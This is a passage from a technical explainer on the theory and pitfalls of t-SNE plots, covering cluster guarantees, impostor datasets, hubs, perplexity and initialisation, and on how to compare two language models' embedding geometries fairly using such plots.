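pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

### From probabilities to positions

Next, t-SNE looks for positions on the plane that reproduce these values. Two points at a distance Dᵢⱼ on the plane have the value

qᵢⱼ = (1/Z) · 1/(1 + Dᵢⱼ²)

where Z makes these values sum to 1 as well. An older method, SNE, used exp(−D²) instead. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, explain that SNE tends to pack clusters tightly together, because a plane has too little room for all the points that are moderately far apart in a high-dimensional space. The t-SNE formula falls more slowly with distance, which spreads the points out. A pair whose value should be 20 times lower than that of two coinciding points ends up 4.4 units apart in t-SNE but only 1.7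 in SNE.

t-SNE measures the mismatch with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE weights each pair's term in its loss by pᵢⱼ. Separating two close neighbours therefore increases the loss a lot, while a wrong distance between two items that were far apart in the original space increases it only a little.

t-SNE can distort distances even when the divergence is 0, the best possible score. The four tokens of model A form a rectangle with sides of 1 and 4. With a perplexity of 2, plotting them as a rectangle with sides of 2.3 and 6.3 makes every qᵢⱼ equal to pᵢⱼ, so the divergence is 0. The long side is 4 times the short one in the data but only 2.7 times in the plot, even though the data are two-dimensional and the plot could have copied them exactly.

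For larger datasets there is no such direct solution, and the algorithm moves the points in many small steps. At each step, the position yᵢ changes in proportion to

Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + Dᵢⱼ²)

Points attract each other when they are too far apart for their pᵢⱼ and repel when they are too close. The divisor weakens the force between distant points, so two halves of a cluster that settle in different parts of the plot may never join.

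t-SNE usually starts from either a tiny random cloud of points or the data's first two principal components. During the first steps, most programs multiply all pᵢⱼ by a constant α, which is called early exaggeration. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) gives 12 as the standard value of α. This multiplication makes attraction dominate, so neighbours gather into clumps before repulsion spreads the clumps out.

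### Well-separated clusters do appear

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that each well-separated cluster shrinks towards a point during early exaggeration. Their proof did not rule out several clusters shrinking towards the same point. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled this out. They call a cluster visible if, on the plot, any two of its points are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside the cluster.

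Their theorem requires the distances within each cluster to be nearly equal and the distances between clusters to be somewhat larger. For example, if there are 1,000 items and no squared distance within a cluster is more than about 10 percent below the typical value, squared distances between clusters must be at least 1.7 times that value. Under such conditions, t-SNE makes every cluster visible with at least 99 percent probability.

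t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are closer together than the clusters' radius. For round, bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, the centres have to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while each cluster has a radius of about √d. In 4,096 dimensions, the centres have to be about 8 apart, and each cluster has a radius of about 64. Arora and colleagues also show that t-SNE can pick out the inner of two clusters with the same centre but different spreads, so a cluster that appears as a separate island in the plot may share its centre with another cluster in the original space.

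The proof shows that points in the same cluster move toward each other, while the clusters' centres hardly move from their random starting positions. Those positions differ slightly by chance, which is enough to keep the clusters apart. The arrangement of the clusters at the end of this phase therefore reflects the random start rather than the data.

The theorem does not cover t-SNE as people normally run it. It describes only the early exaggeration phase and requires α to be much larger than k²√n log n but much smaller than n, where k is the number of clusters and n is the number of items. For two clusters and 1,000 items, the lower limit is about 870, so no value of α qualifies, and the usual value of 12 is far too small. Li and Mossel nevertheless saw the expected result when they ran t-SNE with mostly default settings on 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere.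 The caps became two clear islands, though the arrangement within each carried almost no information.

t-SNE may not show clusters that don't meet the theorem's conditions. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) describes earlier tests on real datasets whose clusters t-SNE did not show at any perplexity tried. A plot without visible clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

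### Islands can exaggerate the clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, so clear islands in the plot don't imply strong clusters in the data. This is because adding the same constant C to all squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so does everything that t-SNE computes from them.

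They measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when the clusters are not separated. Suppose 2σ² = 1 and a point's squared distance is 1 to every other member of its cluster and 4 to every member of the other cluster. The table shows the effect of adding 100 to both squared distances.

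| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1 and 4 | 101 and 104 |
| Ratio of neighbour probabilities | e³, about 20 | e³, about 20 |
| Distances | 1 and 2 | 10.05 and 10.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |

One way to add the constant is to give each point its own extra coordinate, set to √50 for that point and 0 for all others. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between every pair. Independent noise in many dimensions also adds a roughly equal amount to every squared distance.

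Bergam and colleagues use this to build what they call impostor datasets. For any dataset and any way of dividing it into clusters, they can reduce the average silhouette score to any chosen fraction of its original value without changing the set of layouts at which t-SNE can settle. A plot with a perfect score of 1 can be the best possible layout for datasets with scores arbitrarily close to 0. They also made an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The two t-SNE plots look almost the same, although the impostor's clusters are barely separated.

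The impostor dataset keeps the order of all the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours as before. In this construction, t-SNE therefore exaggerates the strength of a grouping that is already in the data. That is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how far apart two groups are than for someone who only wants to know which items belong together.

Points in high-dimensional spaces are often almost equally far from one another, and tiny differences in those distances can greatly change a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two plots t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets that yield those plots even though their squared distances differ by less than 1 percent, or by any smaller margin. They drew several very different pictures from 200 points in this way. A plot alone therefore can't show whether the differences in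 distance behind it are large or tiny. The result doesn't mean that random noise can produce any picture, because they had to design the small differences for the purpose.

Many people reduce the data with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE. This prevents the exact cancellation but doesn't solve the general problem. In a test with 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

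### Central points and outliers

Adding a single point to a dataset can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two separate groups. After they added one point at the average of all the others, the plot no longer showed separate groups.

With so many dimensions, a point in such a cluster is about 45 units from the cluster's centre but about 63 from the other members. A point near the middle of the data is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It takes up a large share of every point's neighbour probabilities, so t-SNE pulls all the points towards it. The effect is strongest at low perplexity. At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE cannot distinguish a dataset with two clear clusters from one with none once each has such a point.

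Real text embeddings are less fragile, but adding 220 such points to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics still halved the plot's silhouette score. The hubs described earlier could have a similar effect in a token table. The near-zero rows of untrained tokens could too if the vectors are not centred, because a token is often closer to the origin than to any other token.

The opposite problem is that t-SNE hides outliers. However far an item is from the rest, its neighbour probabilities must sum to 1, so t-SNE places it near other items. Bergam and colleagues measure a point's isolation by dividing its gap from the other points by the width of those points or by 1, whichever is larger. In a large dataset, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 in any layout t-SNE settles on, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 card users, including 50 fraudsters, PCA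 kept most of the fraudsters apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the honest users. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles did not damage the topic clusters.

### When the data have too many dimensions

Li and Mossel studied an extreme case in which all points are the same distance apart, so every pair has the same pᵢⱼ. With more than three points on a plane, the qᵢⱼ can all be equal only if every point is in the same place, so that is the best layout by t-SNE's measure. The same happens if the perplexity is n − 1 or more, whatever the data.

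They then proved an approximate version for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are all nearly the same distance apart. As the number of dimensions grows, the best layout puts almost all points in a tiny disc. The proof assumes one fixed bandwidth for all points. In practice, t-SNE sets each point's bandwidth from the perplexity, which magnifies small differences in distance and weakens the effect.

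In experiments with 1,000 points and a perplexity of 30, the plot of an ordinary sphere in three dimensions kept much of the local structure. In five dimensions, points from different parts of the sphere began to mix, and in 20 the plot was worse. The points bunched together during early exaggeration and then spread out again, so the result was an uninformative blob rather than a single dot. Even in 100,000 dimensions, the final plot was smaller but had not collapsed.

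Li and Mossel give a simple argument that other ways of drawing the points face limits too. If we divide a plot of 10,000 points into 100 squares, at most 100 points can be alone in their square, so at least 99 percent must share one. On a high-dimensional sphere, no two points are very close, so any two points that share a square look closer than they are. But each point's true nearest neighbour is also far away, so the argument doesn't show that the plot gives any point a wrong neighbour.

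Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask whether a picture can place all neighbours less than some distance r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. This is difficult when an item has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. On a plane, at most five points can lie less than r from the item and still be at least r from one another, so an item with ten such neighbours can't be drawn correctly.

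They proved that for most possible patterns of neighbours among n items, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the pattern grows roughly with the logarithm of n. This holds even if some neighbours may be placed farther apart than some non-neighbours. Clear clusters reduce the number of dimensions needed only if nearly all members of a cluster are neighbours of each other. This result is compatible with the guarantee for t-SNE, because a plot can separate the clusters correctly while scrambling the neighbours inside them.

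These results describe how the number of dimensions needed grows as datasets get larger, and the explicit bounds are weak at ordinary sizes. For 10,000 items with ten neighbours each, the general formula requires only about 1.5 dimensions, so it doesn't rule out a two-dimensional plot. The theorem also applies to random patterns of neighbours. Related words tend to share neighbours, which probably makes them easier to draw, so the hub example is the more practical warning.

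### The start and the perplexity change the gaps

When t-SNE starts from a random layout, the arrangement of the islands means little. Lambert, de Bodt and colleagues (2022), in *SQuadMDS*, note that two runs with different random starts will very probably arrange the islands differently, and warn that readers may then see whatever arrangement they expected. Starting from the first two principal components helps because the islands' initial positions then come from the data. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, note that running early exaggeration for too long can create false clusters in weakly clustered data.

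Haridas and Murray placed 2,000 points along a straight line and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 5. The line broke into many pieces, at different places in each run, from both a random and a PCA start. The PCA start preserved the line better but had a slightly worse final score (−5.476 compared with −5.482, where lower is better), so the run with the lowest score does not always give the most faithful plot.

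They also report a score of only −1.12 for the unbroken line, which suggests that breaking it improves the score, but they scored the line at its small original scale. If the 2,000 points were evenly spaced one unit apart on a straight line, the same formula would give about −5.7, which is better than either run's score. The breaks seem to arise because the algorithm gets stuck, not because the broken line is a better solution.

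Calder and colleagues help explain why t-SNE gets stuck so easily. They studied the limit of very many points in the simplest case, where both the data and the plot have one dimension. There is exactly one smooth best layout, but infinitely many layouts with cuts score equally well. The penalty for separating two neighbours grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them, and a cut affects few of the pairs, so in a large dataset it barely changes the total penalty.

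Haridas and Murray found similar faults in t-SNE plots of a flat square grid of 400 points. In two of nine random starts, the grid twisted and split into two well-separated pieces, although the data had no gap. They also argue that data with perfect rotational symmetry has infinitely many different layouts at which the forces balance, though the proof relies on two conjectures.

Perplexity changes the gaps in the plot even when the algorithm finds the best layout. In the four-token example, raising the perplexity from 2 to 2.5 changes the best layout from a rectangle of 2.3 by 6.3 to one of 0.6 by 1.9. The gap between the animals and the numbers shrinks by more than two-thirds, although the data are the same.

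Arora and colleagues suggest setting perplexity to roughly the expected cluster size, which works only if the clusters are similar in size and that size is roughly known in advance. Much larger values can reveal the overall arrangement. In *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data*, Garriga and Bartumeus (2021) tested perplexities from 1 to 99 percent of the number of items on a fractal built from nested triangles. Small values showed only the fine pattern, and the complete shape began to appear above 30 percent. For a plot of 300 words, 30 percent is a perplexity of 90, well outside the usual range. Garriga and Bartumeus also describe a common compromise for large datasets, which starts from PCA and combines a perplexity of 30 with one of n/100, where n is the number of items.

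### How PCA and UMAP differ

PCA is a linear projection of the data onto the two directions with the most variance, so it never makes two points look further apart than they are. It gives the same picture every time, apart from possible mirror images. Outliers stay visible, but groups that differ in other directions can overlap. For example, if ten cluster centres are equally far from each other, their variance is spread equally over nine directions, so a plot of two directions can show only 22 percent of it. Li and Mossel, and also Coda and colleagues, give examples with ten such clusters that t-SNE separates and PCA doesn't.

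UMAP is much closer to t-SNE. It also builds a network of near neighbours and balances attraction against repulsion, but it minimises a different measure of mismatch. Coda and colleagues cite work showing that t-SNE with stronger attraction produces plots much like UMAP's, with more visible connections between clusters. Some users believe UMAP preserves the overall arrangement better, which Garriga and Bartumeus attribute to its more informative starting layout. t-SNE can use that layout too.

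In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP shared most of the weaknesses described above. It produced similar plots for the real blood cells and their impostor, but placed the clusters differently, so the cancellation is not exact. A single central point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several such points could still change the clusters a lot. UMAP also tended to put outliers inside clusters, while t-SNE more often left them at the edges.

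### The dispute over exploration

t-SNE and UMAP are standard tools in biology, and their sharpest criticism comes from that field. In 2023, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that both are unreliable even for exploring data. Bergam and colleagues summarise their evidence from single-cell genomics, where the plots heavily distorted distances and often misrepresented both neighbours and clusters.

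Defenders reply that t-SNE was never meant to preserve distances. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recommends using it to visualise local neighbourhoods, not as a general method for reducing dimensions. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that its insensitivity to added constants can also be an advantage. If noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance, t-SNE can show groups that the noise would otherwise hide. Garriga and Bartumeus argue that t-SNE can show the overall structure too, if the perplexity is high enough.

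The critics have the better case on distances, since both theory and experiments show that the gaps between islands depend on choices unrelated to the data. t-SNE is also less reliable locally than its defenders claim, because a plane often has no room for all of a point's neighbours, and Chari and Pachter found errors at that scale as well. Its best-supported use is at the scale between these two, where it can suggest which items might form a group. Someone exploring a new dataset loses little by following up a false suggestion, as long as they check the group in the full space before relying on it.

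## Reading and making t-SNE plots of two models

A t-SNE plot depends on the vectors, the items plotted, their colours, the settings and the starting layout. Two plots can therefore look alike even if the models share little geometry, or look different even if the vectors match perfectly.

### What published plots show

In *Diversity as a Reward*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) used t-SNE plots to compare the embedding layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 40,000 instructions with answers, 10,000 each from datasets on common sense, reasoning, mathematics and coding. For each model, they looked up each text's tokens in the token embedding table, averaged the vectors, and made a separate t-SNE plot of the averages. The two plots were not identical but showed similar behaviour, so the researchers concluded that the embedding layers learn comparable representations.

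Untrained token tables would probably give similar plots too. Suppose every row is an independent random vector of length 1, and pᵢ(t) is the share of text i's tokens that are t. The dot product of the averages for texts i and j is then about

Σₜ pᵢ(t) pⱼ(t)

which depends only on the tokens that the two texts share. Code and everyday questions use different words and symbols, and Llama and Qwen split most text the same way, so even two random tables would separate them similarly. Ling and colleagues also removed maths samples containing words such as "python" and "import", which made maths and code easier to tell apart by vocabulary.

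The plots therefore support only the claim that both token tables separate datasets with different vocabularies. One could test whether training adds to the resemblance by randomly reassigning the rows of each table to different tokens and plotting the same texts again.

Four of the six panels for each model show texts that Ling and colleagues selected by their similarity to the datasets' average vectors. One panel shows the 20% of texts least similar to the averages of the other datasets. In any model, selecting texts this way leaves the ones that are easiest to separate, which partly explains why the models' panels look alike. Ling and colleagues also warn that t-SNE loses positional information.

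They also trained a classifier to sort texts into the four subjects, and its accuracy on Qwen2-7B's embedding layer was only about 0.6. This may reflect how they trained the classifier rather than overlap between the groups in that layer. Each training label came from the nearest of four average vectors in the same layer, and a linear classifier could in principle reproduce that rule.

A second example uses dedicated embedding models. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) studied which topics language models write about when the prompt doesn't suggest one. They embedded 40,000 of the generated texts with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and plotted the vectors with UMAP. To check that the plot did not depend on the embedding model, they repeated it with Llama-embed-nemotron-8b and called the results "strikingly similar".

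For the second plot, however, Kwon and Zou raised UMAP's number of neighbours from 5 to 8 "to improve visual comparability". This setting works much like perplexity. If someone adjusts it until two plots look alike, the adjustment accounts for part of the resemblance. They could have avoided this problem by showing both models at 5 and at 8. The plots still support the point they needed, that both embedding models group the texts into similar topics, but are weak evidence about how either model arranges texts within a topic.

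A plot of single tokens may have no islands at all. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) plots the token table of Mistral NeMo with t-SNE. Numbers, professions and animals each tend to lie near one another, but the plot is mostly uniform. The paper also plots a table whose vectors come from small pictures of each token's characters. That plot has prominent clusters, but they correspond to token length, not meaning. Two models could likewise have matching islands because both separate short tokens from long ones, or common tokens from rare ones. Recolouring the plots by token length, frequency and writing system will reveal this.

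Some plots that mention both Llama and Qwen compare texts the models wrote rather than their embedding spaces. *Invisible Traces* (2025) used a third model, ModernBERT, to embed texts that various language models had written. The Llama and Qwen texts overlapped in the t-SNE plot, which suggests that the two families write similarly.

### Ten topics that match and nothing else

The t-SNE plots of two models can look like strong evidence of a shared geometry even when the models arrange the texts within each topic independently. Suppose both models sort 1,000 texts into the same ten topics of 100, with wide gaps between the topics. Both plots will show ten clusters, and colouring the dots by topic will give each cluster a single colour.

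The neighbour overlap shows otherwise. With k = 10, all of a text's nearest neighbours are in its own topic, so each neighbour in one model has a 10 in 99 chance of also being one of its neighbours in the other model.

| Pairing of the texts | Expected neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10/99, about 0.10 |
| Shuffled within topics | 10/99, about 0.10 |
| Shuffled freely | 10/999, about 0.01 |

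The overlap is ten times what free shuffling gives but no higher than what shuffling within topics gives, so the models share only the topics. If the overlap were 0.30, the models would have 22 percent of the possible agreement beyond the topics, calculated as (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10).

A high CKA, even a debiased one, wouldn't prove that the two models share the same embedding geometry either, because shared groups alone can produce a high score, as in the earlier example of the four benchmarks.

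Colouring by topic cannot show this kind of mismatch. If two texts on the same topic swap positions in one model, the dots and their colours stay the same. A plot without colours or labels is even less informative, because it stays the same no matter which texts are swapped.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, give a smaller example with 20 points in five classes. When two sets of points share the class centres but not the arrangement within classes, RSA over all pairs is 0.93, while a local version of the score is −0.16. When the arrangement within each class is identical but the classes have moved, RSA over all pairs is 0.14 and the local score is 1.00.

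They then compared 16 language models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on web text. The local score was about 0.10 for the smallest neighbourhoods, and RSA over all pairs was about 0.53. These figures have different chance levels because the local score uses only pairs of texts that are neighbours in at least one model. If the models were unrelated, about half of these pairs would be close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. The correlation would then be about −0.6, so 0.10 may be far above chance. A second version of the score, which avoids this bias by weighting pairs by their closeness in both models, was also lower for close pairs. Local agreement is therefore probably weaker than agreement over all pairs, but the size of the gap is hard to judge.

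Real language models seem to share more of their geometry than the two models in the ten-topic example do. Within groups of 50 related sentences, Wu and Khosla measured an RSA of 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning and 0.33 for sentences with the same syntactic form, compared with 0.48 for a varied set of sentences. In a separate test, giving one of the two models paraphrases lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, so shared wording does not explain most of the agreement.

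*Back into Plato's Cave* reports even closer agreement among six language models given descriptions of pictures. Within each category of picture, the rank correlations between the models' distances were 0.94 to 0.98. Some of this agreement may come from the shared wording of the descriptions. These findings come from scores computed within groups, and topic-coloured t-SNE plots would have looked the same without this agreement.

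### Matching models with different plots

The simplest example of a misleading difference is two t-SNE plots of the same model. The vectors are identical, so every similarity score is perfect, but different random starts can put the clusters in different places. *Joint Characterization of Multiscale Information in High Dimensional Data* (2021) shows a similar effect with an artificial image that gets brighter along its diagonal. t-SNE separated the brightness levels correctly but placed them in an arbitrary order, and repeated runs with the same settings differed slightly. The first principal component recovered the right order.

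Putting both models' raw vectors into a single t-SNE plot can also make identical geometries look different. Suppose model B is an exact copy of model A after a random rotation in thousands of dimensions, and all vectors have length 1. A text's vector in A is then almost at right angles to every vector in B, including its own copy, so it is about 1.41 away from each of them. Two related texts within A, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, are only 1 apart. Nearly all of a text's neighbours therefore come from its own model, and t-SNE draws separate clusters for each model.

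The separation shows only that the two models use different axes or that their vectors differ in typical length. Different axes are normal for models trained from different starting weights.

Plots can also differ because the items do, as with Llama's multi-digit numbers, so a fair comparison plots only items that both models have.

### Four designs

The designs below differ in how they connect the two models. The last column gives the result one would expect in the ten-topic example.

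| Design | What it can reveal | In the ten-topic example |
|---|---|---|
| Two plots side by side, coloured by topic | Whether each model separates the topics | Ten single-coloured islands in both |
| One joint plot after alignment | Whether an item lands near its partner from the other model | Ten mixed islands, with partners scattered inside them |
| One model's plot, coloured by clusters from the other | Whether the models find the same groups without topic labels | One colour per island with ten clusters, mixed colours with fifty |
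| One model's plot, coloured by each item's neighbour overlap | Where the models agree locally | Low values everywhere, with no meaningful pattern |

Placing the two plots side by side is the easiest design to make, but the reader has to match the items by eye. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) note that this becomes tiring and confusing with thousands of points, especially if the two plots have different distortions. Their tool, *Emblaze*, instead animates the points moving from one layout to the other. It draws trails for points whose neighbours change considerably. It finds those neighbours in the full embedding space, so distortions in the plots don't affect which points get trails.

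*Joint plot after alignment.* One first maps model A's vectors into model B's space and then runs t-SNE on both sets together. However, fitting the map can itself create the agreement. Suppose we pair 300 random 4,096-dimensional vectors with 300 unrelated random ones. The vectors in each set are nearly at right angles to one another, so a rotation can carry one set almost exactly onto the other. After the best rotation, the average cosine similarity between paired vectors is about 0.98, and the joint plot would show a near-perfect match even though the sets are unrelated. A comparison of a few hundred words has the same problem. One should therefore fit the map on some items and plot only others.

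Plotting held-out items removes this problem but doesn't show that the models share more than topics. In the ten-topic example, a map fitted on half the texts can learn where the topics lie and then place the other texts on the right islands. The partners still need a numerical check.

*Unsupervised Manifold Alignment with Joint Multidimensional Scaling* (2022) tests a method that places two datasets on one plane without knowing which items are pairs. For each item, the test measures the percentage of points in the other dataset that lie closer to it than its true partner does. Guessing gives 50 percent. On five pairs of datasets, the figure was between 0.9 and 20 percent in two dimensions, and lower for all five in 16 dimensions.

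Even a low figure on this check needs to be compared with a baseline from within the groups. In the ten-topic example, where the models share only the topics, about half the texts in the right topic would lie closer than the true partner. That is only 5 percent of all texts, which would look like an excellent score.

One way to test whether the models share groups is to cluster Qwen's vectors in the full space and colour Llama's plot by those clusters. This is usually the best choice because it requires no map between the models and no labels from people. The adjusted Rand index measures the agreement between separate clusterings of the two full spaces. Increasing the number of clusters tests finer groups. If the colours fill whole islands at ten clusters but mix completely at fifty, the models probably share topics but not the finer groups within them.

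*Colours from neighbour overlap.* *Embedding Comparator* (Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, 2019) scores every item by how many of its nearest neighbours the two models share and colours the plots by this score. It uses PCA by default because PCA gives the same picture every time. Small patches of high agreement can arise by chance. In the ten-topic example, about 60 of the 1,000 texts would share three or more of their ten neighbours by chance, so the plot needs a shuffled copy next to it.

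Interviews by both teams suggest that people who work with embeddings know these problems well. Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 users. One had given up t-SNE because "you can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE," and another had similar doubts about Procrustes alignment. Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine experts, one of whom found t-SNE useful mainly for embeddings whose structure was already familiar.

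### A procedure for plotting two models

The following steps work for token tables, hidden states and text embeddings.

1. **Choose the items and prepare both sets identically.** For token tables, use shared tokens, drop those that the models hardly saw in training, and then centre the vectors. If one model's vectors go through PCA before t-SNE, the other's should too, with the same number of components.

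2. **Compute the scores before drawing anything.** Neighbour overlap and debiased CKA, each with free shuffles and shuffles within groups, are a reasonable minimum. Doing this first prevents an attractive plot from influencing the choice of score, layer or items.

3. **Fix the starting layout.** Start each plot from that model's own first two principal components, then rotate or mirror one finished plot to match the other. Turning a flat picture involves only one angle, so it can hardly create agreement the way a rotation in thousands of dimensions can. Starting both models from the same layout makes the plots easier to compare, but islands tend to stay near where they began, so their matching positions would then be no evidence of a match.

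4. **Vary the seed and the perplexity.** Use the same settings for both models and show all the results, at least in an appendix. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for the hidden states of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. It reports consistent trends at perplexities of 5, 15, 30 and 50. A few random starts are also worth adding, because a PCA start hides how much the layout can vary. Two random starts of the same model show how different two plots can look when the vectors are identical.

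5. **Report how many true neighbours each plot keeps.** For each item, list its ten nearest neighbours in the full space and its ten nearest on the plane, and count how many appear in both lists. The average divided by ten is the share of neighbours that the plot keeps. If each plot keeps 40 percent, and the losses are independent, only 16 percent of the neighbours that the models really share will be visible in both. Chatzimparmpas (2020), in *t-viSNE*, describes an interactive tool for inspecting how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods and how the settings affect it.

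6. **Show a shuffled control.** For a plot coloured by the other model's clusters, shuffle the colours once freely and once within topics. For a joint plot, shuffle the pairs, fit the map again, and draw the held-out items in the same way. If a colleague can't pick out the real plot from several controls, the plot adds nothing to the evidence.

7. **Put the scores next to the plots.** *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026), which compares embedding models for tables of data, is a good example. It shows the same t-SNE plots under several colour schemes and treats them only as a qualitative check on its numerical results. It also warns that the apparent sizes of clusters are not comparable between models.

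Someone comparing 300 words in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-1.5B could finish all of these steps in an afternoon. With so few words, the plot might show only a few clusters, and the word list would largely determine which ones. If the list contained only numbers and animals, any two competent models would probably produce two clusters. Random shared tokens from the same frequency band are a harder test because nobody chose them to form obvious groups.

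### Claims that a plot can and cannot support

A plot made this way can support these claims:

- Both models separate certain groups of items, if the islands persist across seeds and perplexities and the groups also appear in the full space.
- The groups in one model correspond to those in the other, if the colours come from the other model's clusters and the shuffled control looks clearly different.
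- A particular word or group may sit differently in the two models, which gives a reason to look up its neighbours in the full space.
- Something may be wrong with the data, for example if all the untrained tokens form one island.

These claims need other evidence:

- *The models arrange items alike inside the islands.* This needs neighbour overlap or RSA, with a baseline from shuffling within groups.
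- *The islands are equally far apart or equally tight in both models.* As Bergam and colleagues proved, strongly and weakly separated data can have the same t-SNE plot, so this needs distances from the full space.
- *The models differ, because their plots do.* Random starts, different settings or unaligned axes can produce the difference.
- *Llama is more similar to Qwen than to Gemma.* Ranking pairs of models needs a score with the same items and a comparable baseline for every pair.
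- *Training made the models alike.* For whole texts, this needs a baseline from untrained copies of both models.
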